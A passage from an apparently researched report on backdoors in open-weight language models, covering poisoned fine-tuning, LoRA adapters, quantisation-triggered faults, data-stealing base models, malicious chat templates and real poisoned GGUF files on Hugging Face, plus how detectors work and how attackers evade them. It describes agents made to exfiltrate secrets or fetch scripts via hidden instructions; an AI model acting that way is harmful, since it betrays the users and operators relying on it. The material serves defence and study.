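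The overlap is positive if changes that improve ordinary work also strengthen the backdoor, and negative if they weaken it. A backdoor therefore tends to last if it starts out strong and clean training does not weaken it. The strengthened version starts out stronger and has a more favourable overlap, without access to the developer's data.

The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming test, but only 6.7% once it had the basic backdoor, so a developer who compared the two would have noticed that something was wrong. The same comparison would not have exposed the backdoor in the smaller models, because the originals solved none of the tasks.

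Other experiments also found that backdoors can partly survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted articles about as accurately as one trained from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%). *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills during successive rounds of fine-tuning also help it keep a backdoor.

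Clean training can sometimes disable a backdoor completely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made a trigger phrase work more than 90% of the time, and that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public collection, but their file-path backdoor's success rate only fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. The results probably differ because the first backdoor produced harmful answers, which those preferences directly train against, while the second produced a computer command. If so, later training removes a backdoor mainly when it happens to cover the behaviour that the attacker planted, and a recipient who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't choose training that covers it.

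Huang and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor without finding out its trigger. They planted a second backdoor in the compromised model, hoping to overwrite the first, and then trained the model to ignore the second trigger. In 115 experiments on one eight-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. The method was less reliable when the attacker had planted several backdoors together.

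### Adapters and merged models

Most adapters, the small sets of weights that people add to a base model, use a method called LoRA, for which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give this formula:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

W₀ is one of the base model's tables of weights, which the method does not change. B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank. Multiplying them gives a table the same size as W₀. The trainer also chooses α, which controls the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

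The small rank limits how varied the changes to the table can be, but not how strong they are. At rank 1, A is a single row that measures how closely the input matches some pattern, and B is a single column that is added to the output when the input matches. A backdoor is a rule of roughly this form, so it can fit in a small file. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably produce backdoored adapters. It also notes that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, which people often use after only a quick check.

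Since an adapter holds only the change to a model's weights, the same file can be applied to many models. Its tables must match the model's in size, so in practice it is used with the base model it was made for and other fine-tuned versions of that base. The backdoor may work less well on a version that differs greatly from the original. Adapters for image generators spread especially widely. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) reports that individual popular adapters on Civitai, a site for sharing such models, are downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times.

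Users also merge adapters, for example to combine a claims-handling skill with a polite writing style. The simplest way is to add both adapters' changes to the base weights. If one adapter contains a backdoor, it can survive the merge, because the other adapter's changes don't cancel it unless they happen to oppose it. Averaging the two adapters instead halves each change, which may weaken the backdoor. Either way, the recipient gets a single set of weights and can no longer see the separate adapters.

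An attacker can also use merging to hide a backdoor. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes taking a published adapter, training a poisoned version on made-up examples, and merging that version with the clean original so that the result still works normally. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, and can republish a respected adapter under another account with the backdoor included.

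### A fault that appears on rounding

Quantisation triggers some backdoors. It shrinks a model's file by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. If those values are 0.1 apart, every weight from 0.45 up to 0.55 becomes 0.5, so an attacker can change a weight within that range without changing the quantised model.

Rounding one weight has little effect, but a model has billions of them. Suppose an output depends on the sum of 1,000 weights, each equal to 0.46. The sum is 460 at full precision and 500 when each weight is rounded to 0.5. In a model that nobody has tampered with, some weights round up and others round down, so the errors largely cancel, but an attacker can choose the weights so that the errors add up.

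The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves and works out, for each weight, the range of values that round to the same number. They then train the model again to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The full-precision model now passes its tests, but rounding its weights brings back the misbehaviour. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) adds that coarser rounding can widen the ranges and so leave more room to hide the fault.

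*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed the effect in image classifiers. On one set of images, the backdoor worked 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% of the time at four bits per weight. When *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack on one type of classifier, the backdoor already worked more than 90% of the time at eight bits.

The popular methods for making GGUF files looked harder to attack because they fit the rounding scale to each small block of weights, so changing one weight can shift the ranges of its neighbours. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that approximate ranges were enough for an attack. They tested three language models and nine GGUF types, and a single full-precision model could carry the fault for all nine. The gap between the full-precision and quantised versions was 88.7 percentage points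 for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

In the attack by Egashira and colleagues, the person who quantises the model is honest and follows the normal procedure. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) lists other attacks that tamper with the quantisation tool instead. Liu and Tsai found that makers of GGUF files leave out the details needed to repeat the conversion. This omission matters for attacks on the tool, but full records would not expose Egashira and colleagues' attack, because the conversion happened as recorded. An insurer that tests the publisher's full-precision model and then installs a quantised copy has not tested the model it uses.

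### Base models that expose a fine-tuner's data

A corrupted base model can also reveal the training data of whoever fine-tunes it. For the claims model, that data could include private details from insurance claims.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest publisher could use a model it releases to steal another company's data. Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. A company then fine-tunes the model on private examples and opens it to the public. The model learns the new questions but keeps its hidden response to the secret instruction. The publisher sends that instruction through the ordinary chat service and collects the private questions that the model repeats.

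Zhang and colleagues tested four models of between 3 and 32 billion parameters. In realistic conditions they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word, rising to 94.9% when they already knew the questions' opening words. The backdoor did not make the models noticeably worse at ordinary work. The models' scores on a broad knowledge test moved by at most one percentage point, and those on a test of following instructions rose.

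The attack relies on a common fine-tuning setting that trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers. Training only on the answers should remove most of what the attacker depends on. Zhang and colleagues tried other defences, including longer training and adding random noise to protect individual records, but these either failed or made the model noticeably worse.

Two papers from 2024 had already described weaker forms of the idea. *Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models* altered weights so that fine-tuning would write individual examples directly into them, and recovered dozens of examples. *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* made it easier to tell whether a record the attacker already held was in the training data. Revealing that alone can be damaging, for instance if the data covers only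 people who have made a disability claim.

### "Model-as-a-Trojan"

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built an adapter that makes an agent steal a secret without any trigger phrase. They work for JFrog, which sells security tools for software supply chains. They trained the adapter for Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, in roughly three hours on one workstation.

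If the model can run commands on a computer, the adapter makes it issue one on the first turn of a conversation. The command reads a stored secret and sends it out through DNS, the service that computers use to look up internet addresses. The model then answers the user's question normally. Someone who tries the model as a plain chatbot sees nothing unusual, because the model can't run commands there.

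Haryati and Zychlinski tested five formats for requesting tools in each of nine computing environments, and the altered model behaved as they intended in all 45 combinations. In 20 of these, the intended behaviour was to fail quietly or do nothing, because something the attack needs was missing. In a separate test, behind a firewall that blocked everything except DNS, the secret got out in five of six formats. Written instructions not to run such commands failed in all 20 trials. The unmodified model never attempted the theft in 24 trials. The altered model completed all 12 ordinary test tasks, and the original completed 11.

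The demonstration covers one model at one size, one agent program and six opening messages. The model had memorised a fixed command for reading one fake secret, and the command fails if the computer lacks a particular program. In a tool format unseen in training, the model acted in only two of nine environments. The attack also requires the agent to run the model's first command without asking anyone for approval. Either cutting the network connection or restricting DNS to approved names stopped the theft.

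### Demonstrations and finds on public hubs

Researchers created all the backdoors described so far in this section, planting them in their own models and measuring the results. The same is true of the other weight backdoors that Haryati and Zychlinski survey, including one that a security company reported training for under $50. The malicious models they cite from public hubs were pickle files containing harmful code.

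These sources therefore document no backdoor in the weights of a model in circulation. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the hubs' scanners look for code and would pass a backdoored safetensors file. Finding a backdoor in weights requires different methods.

Models with openly weakened safety are in circulation. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines 14 small models drawn from a survey of Hugging Face, including some whose makers had deliberately removed refusals or trained them on harmful data. Only some of the model cards reviewed for the study had safety notes. A recipient who skips the card, or finds nothing useful in it, could unknowingly install one of these models even though no attacker had hidden anything.

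### Faults that nobody planted

Publishers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a fine-tuner can accidentally undo some of that training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several findings that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. The examples contain nothing for a content filter to catch. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work which found that harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representation can degrade safety.

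The cause is probably similar to what weakens backdoors. Fine-tuning improves the behaviour in its examples, but its loss does not protect older behaviour that the examples leave out. If the software company trained the claims model only on claims, the insurer cannot assume that the base model's safety results still hold. The side effects can also go beyond lost refusals. Training on one narrow task has made models behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

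Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the standard experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes picks up the preference for cats, although no training example mentions them. This could matter to a company that trains on text from another model, since reading the text would not reveal the trait.

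Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student model learned a preference for wolves from data whose system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that identified it as Qwen. An accidental trait can therefore stay hidden, much as a planted one can, if the person testing the model uses a different system prompt from the one used in deployment.

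These results come from models whose weights are public. The researchers who discovered subliminal learning also reliably produced it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

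## Can a recipient find a hidden behaviour before using the model?

Before the insurer uses the claims model, it can send the model test prompts and look for bad answers. Suppose a fraction p of such prompts contain the trigger. If the insurer picks n prompts independently, the probability that all of them miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. It must also notice when that happens, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but harder if it wrongly approves a claim, since that may look like an ordinary mistake.

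An attacker can make p practically zero. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in one experiment, which is four tokens from the model's vocabulary of 49,152. There are nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences, so random text would almost never contain it. Real customers' letters are no better as test prompts, because an attacker will choose a phrase that customers don't write. If 30,000 such letters produce no bad answer, the insurer can expect customers to set off a backdoor rarely, if ever, but it still doesn't know what the model will do when the attacker writes in.

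Triggers are often less exact than their makers intended. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. Inexact triggers are easier for a tester to find, but an attacker could train the model further to ignore partial or altered versions.

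A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, or when several short strings appear at different points in a conversation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds two other triggers, the name of a connected tool and an agent's set of permissions. Testing the model in a chat window would not reveal such a trigger.

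*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model can typically do no more than this, because they lack the training data and cannot compare the weights with the originals. But the insurer runs the model on its own machines, so with enough expertise it can also examine what happens inside the model.

### Searching for the trigger

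A program can search for text that makes the model misbehave, but the recipient needs the weights and some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

They first tried methods that start with arbitrary text and repeatedly change it in ways calculated to make the bad behaviour more likely. These never recovered the planted trigger but did find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safety training. Jailbreaks can work on models that nobody has tampered with, so finding one does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

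Hughes and colleagues did better with a cruder method. They tested about 24,000 tokens plus the planted trigger on about 150 prompts each, or some 3.6 million prompts per model. The trigger ranked first among the candidates in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. A recipient doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot add it to the list. They could try every single token in the vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

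False leads were common too. One model labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, and 97% of random candidates made it call dangerous prompts safe, so the trigger did not stand out. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false leads by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the input and the weights behind the model's normal behaviour. Planted triggers usually suppressed this link more than jailbreaks did.

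Triggers that depend on meaning, such as any mention of a future year, are hard to find even when the investigator knows exactly what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues reported on the Alignment Forum that they recovered such triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Traces of the poisoned training data

Microsoft, which sells security software, published a scanner in February 2026 that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built it, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

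1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often produces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each for three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
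4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The team tested the method on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In most of the misses, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or scored outside the top ten.

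Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two existing detectors on the models with a fixed output. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector found.

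| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-3-270m | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both competing methods performed worse than their developers had reported. The comparison is not fully reliable, because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 listed, so the team may have run it on slightly different sets.

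Detection methods are often tested on backdoors that make a model produce a fixed output, which are probably easy to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, in which every backdoor was meant to produce a fixed sentence. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for checking a model before use mainly cover backdoors of this kind.

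Microsoft's scanner does not need to know the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of harm. For fixed outputs it measures how similar the answers are, and for insecure code it runs a program that finds security flaws. Other harms would need other checks. Microsoft warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and is no "silver bullet". It would probably miss Haryati and Zychlinski's adapter, which has no trigger phrase to recover.

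Later work casts doubt on how widely the approach applies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them. Hughes and colleagues object that the method assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, whereas its position can vary or it can be spread over the text.

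### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. A backdoor's trigger changes them, and a simple classifier can learn to recognise the change from examples. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly, in models with one and eight billion parameters. But someone has to know the trigger to produce the examples, so this is more useful for monitoring a known backdoor than for discovering one.

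Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need examples. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't trigger the backdoor, the clean model learns only the suspect model's normal behaviour. The team then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and looks for large differences.

The team tested 12 suspect models with seven to nine billion parameters each. Eight had backdoors, and in all eight, prompts containing the trigger produced far larger differences than ordinary prompts. A recipient does not have prompts containing the trigger, but related prompts often stand out too. One model had a backdoor that activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although it did not contain the trigger.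 However, the team had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a recipient's own prompts might not include any.

The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate comparable to Microsoft's. It also works poorly for arbitrary strings. Nothing is close in meaning to a random password, so no related prompt will reveal it.

An attacker could try to hide a backdoor by keeping the model's activations close to those of a clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues did this to the Harry Potter backdoor, the trigger's success rate dropped from 100% to 48% at the mildest setting, while the related group's rank fell from 1st to 31st. Hughes and colleagues tried something similar with other backdoors. In their three smaller models, backdoors that made the output negative still worked about 68% of the time, but those that stopped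 the model refusing harmful requests worked about 9% of the time, down from 39% without the disguise. How much the disguise weakens a backdoor therefore seems to depend on the behaviour, though Hughes and colleagues did not report running a detector on the disguised models.

### Comparing the weights with the base model

If the insurer knows which base model the software company started from, it can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones. This gives the exact change:

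ΔW = W − W₀

Most of that change comes from learning to handle claims, and the difficulty lies in finding a backdoor among it. Khilar measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar scores the same tokens in several clean fine-tuned versions, and converts each raw score into

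(score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

The token with the highest result is the best candidate for part of the trigger. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, that token was "ledger", so an investigator could then try phrases containing that word.

To use the method, the recipient needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but does not have to run the suspect model. In tests on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors and flagged none of six clean models.

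The method failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. Khilar trained backdoored models with an extra penalty for scoring high on the method's test. The method then missed both backdoors at every penalty strength. The triggers still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. The experiments also used an artificial task and did not include models much larger than a billion parameters.

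Other detectors based on weights are less accurate on larger models. Khilar cites one that distinguished poisoned from clean adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with seven billion, it scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One such detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model before it could classify any. The TrojAI programme likewise concluded that analysing weights works best on small models, when clean models are available for comparison.

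Even a perfect comparison would show only the changes made to the base model. If the base model's publisher planted the backdoor, both sets of weights contain it, and subtracting one from the other hides it.

### What the undetectability theorem covers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish models that contain them from models that ordinary training produces. They constructed two kinds, both of which rely on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

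One method defeats a detector that can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks the input for a valid digital signature and makes the model misbehave if it finds one. Anyone without the attacker's key would have to forge a signature to trigger the behaviour. The other method defeats a detector that can read every weight. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training to hide a faint pattern in weights that look ordinary and random.

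The proof for the second kind covers only networks with a single layer of random weights drawn from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of a pretrained model do not follow any distribution that can be written down, and that signals in a network with many layers interact in ways the proof doesn't address. Language models have many layers and extensively trained weights, so the proof does not establish that backdoors in them are undetectable.

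Researchers have since extended the result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but its construction relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved the stronger result that backdoors in a large class of deep networks can be undetectable even with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, which differs from a trigger phrase in a chatbot. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies similar ideas to modern networks but has no full proof.

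*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that the usual way of planting backdoors cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose an attacker trains a model on m examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and the model learns to recognise new triggers. A defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well, so the attacker cannot use this method to teach a model a rule that the defender could not also learn.

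In experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, when the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

Kaneko's result is of limited help to the insurer because the defender must already have examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes a secret rule directly into the weights, as researchers did in 2024 with a small cryptographic program built into a language model's architecture. A dishonest publisher has the access to do that. So the theory allows for scanners that catch ordinary poisoning, but not for one guaranteed to work on every network.

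### Cleaning without finding the fault

The insurer could skip the search and try to damage any backdoor the model might contain. The obvious method is more fine-tuning, but Zhan and colleagues found that a strengthened backdoor can survive it.

Pruning removes parts of a model, in the hope that a backdoor occupies fewer of them than ordinary skills do. Hughes and colleagues found that its effect depends on the hidden behaviour. For backdoors that suppress refusals, removing half of the attention heads, components that relate different parts of the text to one another, reduced the success rate from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that make the output negative, removing half of the components reduced the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar drop in test scores. Removing 90% raised the success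 rate of these backdoors to between 61% and 81%, while the models' test scores fell to the level of guessing.

Resetting suspicious weights can fail too. Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The weights that reveal a trigger are evidently not always the ones that make it work. *LLM Forensics* similarly reports that switching off the activation features that detected the trigger rarely stopped the behaviour.

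Merging a suspect model with a clean one may dilute a backdoor, but an attacker can prepare for this as well. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* concerns backdoors whose effect depends on merging, so a merge meant to remove a backdoor could activate it.

The insurer also can't directly tell whether any of these methods worked. Researchers measure success by trying the trigger before and after applying a method, but the insurer doesn't know the trigger. It can measure only how much the method damages ordinary performance.

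### How much a clean scan is worth

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence". It can still be evidence of absence, and how strong depends on how often the scanner misses:

odds of a backdoor after a clean scan = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and the insurer's scanner performs as Microsoft's did on fixed outputs, missing 12% of backdoors and raising no false alarms. A clean scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800.

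That calculation holds only if the backdoor resembles those in the test. If the scanner always misses a certain kind of backdoor, a clean scan doesn't change the odds that the model contains one. Attackers can also build such backdoors on purpose, because anyone can run a published scanner on their own model and keep changing the model until it passes before uploading it.

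## How can a chat template or an agent configuration file take over a system?

An attacker can make a model misbehave without altering its weights. The chat template supplies part of the text the model reads before every reply, and a programming agent's project files can give the agent instructions or start programs on its user's computer. Anyone can edit the template or these files with ordinary tools.

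### How a template builds the model's input

Suppose a customer tells the insurer's claims model that a pipe has burst. The model asks when, and the customer replies, "Last night. What is covered?" The chat program stores three separate messages, each labelled with its sender. The template joins them into one text:

1. For each message in turn, write the marker for its sender, the message itself, and the marker that ends it.
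2. After the last message, write the marker that opens the model's answer.

Most templates use Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Legitimate templates need conditions, for example to describe tools only when the model has some. An attacker can add a condition at the start of the template that inserts an operator's instruction to recommend a certain repair firm if the customer's latest message contains the words "what is". The model then reads four messages, the first of which appears to come from the insurer. The chat window still shows three because it displays the stored messages, not the text that the template made from them.

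Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the attack precisely. If m is the conversation, T the honest template, τ the trigger phrase and π the hidden instruction, the altered template T′ produces

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When the trigger is present, the template puts the hidden instruction ahead of the operator's own, where models give instructions the most authority. Otherwise, the model reads the same text as before and behaves as it always did. The change requires fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

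A template normally cannot control the computer that loads it. In 2024, however, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, processed templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run Python code when somebody loaded the file. JFrog describes this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, as the only publicly known case of its kind for GGUF. Version 0.2.72 fixed it, but the fix does not stop a template from inserting a malicious instruction, because templates are meant to insert text.

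### Why tests of the weights find nothing

The attacker replaces the chat template but doesn't change the weights, so if the insurer compares the weights with those of a clean copy, it will find no difference. A scanner that writes its own prompts, as Microsoft's backdoor scanner does, may never run the template that came with the model.

Testing the whole package through a chat window runs the template, but it reveals the attack only if the tester happens to use the trigger. Filters on incoming messages usually miss the attack too, because they inspect what the customer wrote before the template adds its instruction. A filter on the model's answers is more likely to catch it, since the attack does harm only if the repair firm's name appears there.

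Reading the template is much easier than searching the weights, because the condition and the hidden instruction are both written out as text. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* concludes that the barrier to finding them is practical, as people do not yet treat templates as code that needs a security review.

### Pillar's demonstrations

Pillar, which sells a product that flags malicious GGUF files, publicised the attack in July 2025. Its *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described an altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini that answered most questions normally but inserted a malicious script when a user asked for a web page. Phi-4-mini needs a special template to use tools, so an unusual template would not have looked suspicious.

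Fogel also found that a user who checked a model's template on Hugging Face might not see the one in the file they downloaded. A GGUF repository often holds several files containing the same model quantised to different sizes. The website displayed only the first file's template, so an attacker could put a clean template there and a poisoned one in the file that most people download.

Pillar reported this to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the issue was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that the company would make no immediate change. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, loaded embedded templates without showing them to the user. Its makers replied that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models.

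In their 2026 experiments, Fogel and colleagues at Pillar and Fujitsu tested 18 models and four programs for running them. When the trigger appeared, a hidden instruction to answer wrongly cut the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Hidden instructions to include an attacker's web address worked more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change.

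The team also tested agents in 3,868 trials from two standard benchmarks. The templates redirected the agents' use of tools, and none of the benchmarks' defences against injected instructions prevented this. The team then attacked two real agent programs, BrowserUse, which operates a web browser, and OpenHands, which writes software. These attacks stole credentials and planted harmful code. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the poisoned files.

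Fogel and colleagues argue that the attack depends on a model's ability to follow instructions rather than on a malfunction. A more capable model could therefore be easier to hijack, and training it to follow operators more faithfully would not help.

### Looking for poisoned templates on Hugging Face

Splunk, which sells software for analysing security data, then checked whether anyone was using the attack. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a survey of the GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The site listed 156,838 models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. A program read roughly the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to include the template but not the weights. Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left about 1,200 distinct records, and further grouping left about 50 templates to inspect.

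Hodgkinson looked especially for files whose embedded template differed from the one on the repository's page. Some did, but the differences were stylistic or adapted the template to other software. Hodgkinson found no malicious template and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited".

Hodgkinson's figure of fifty is far lower than other counts. Pillar counted about 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month, and Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April. A backdoor takes fewer than ten lines, so a survey that groups similar templates could overlook one. Hodgkinson's result makes widespread poisoning unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against isolated cases.

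*Canary*, an undated web page about a scanner of that name, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, with no false alarms. Some of the difference between surveys may come from how they define "malicious", such as whether they include a researcher's harmless demonstration.

### The five models found in November 2026

Malspark, a security project that also publishes a free scanner for GGUF files, released the first detailed report of real attacks. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the scan analysed 572,184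 templates. Düzgün found five malicious models, about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. They came from two accounts, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November.

| Account | Models | Downloads | What the template adds | What has to happen next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | An instruction to begin every answer with a certain command | A person copies the command and runs it |
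| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A false system instruction to fetch and run a script | An agent obeys it and has permission to run commands |

The Mir2k account offered "uncensored" models, which are modified to stop refusing requests. It uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, but each file already had a Windows program attached after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of a file listed in the file's header, so it skipped the program and the models worked normally.

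On 26 November the account replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. From then on, the models began their answers with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line program. If a user ran the command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The program could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and the webcam, and give an outsider control of the computer. It also mined cryptocurrency when the machine was idle. People who had downloaded a model before 26 November also had the hidden program, but not the template that produced the command.

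The timdedid models were three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, aimed at security professionals. Their template was triggered by any message containing "What is", a phrase so common that an ordinary user would soon set it off. The hidden instruction targeted agents that could use PowerShell and was to make them download a script. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

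Loading any of the five models did no harm. The first attack needed a person to run a strange command, and the second needed a model that followed the instructions and an agent with command-line access. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report that independently checked some of the findings, states that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

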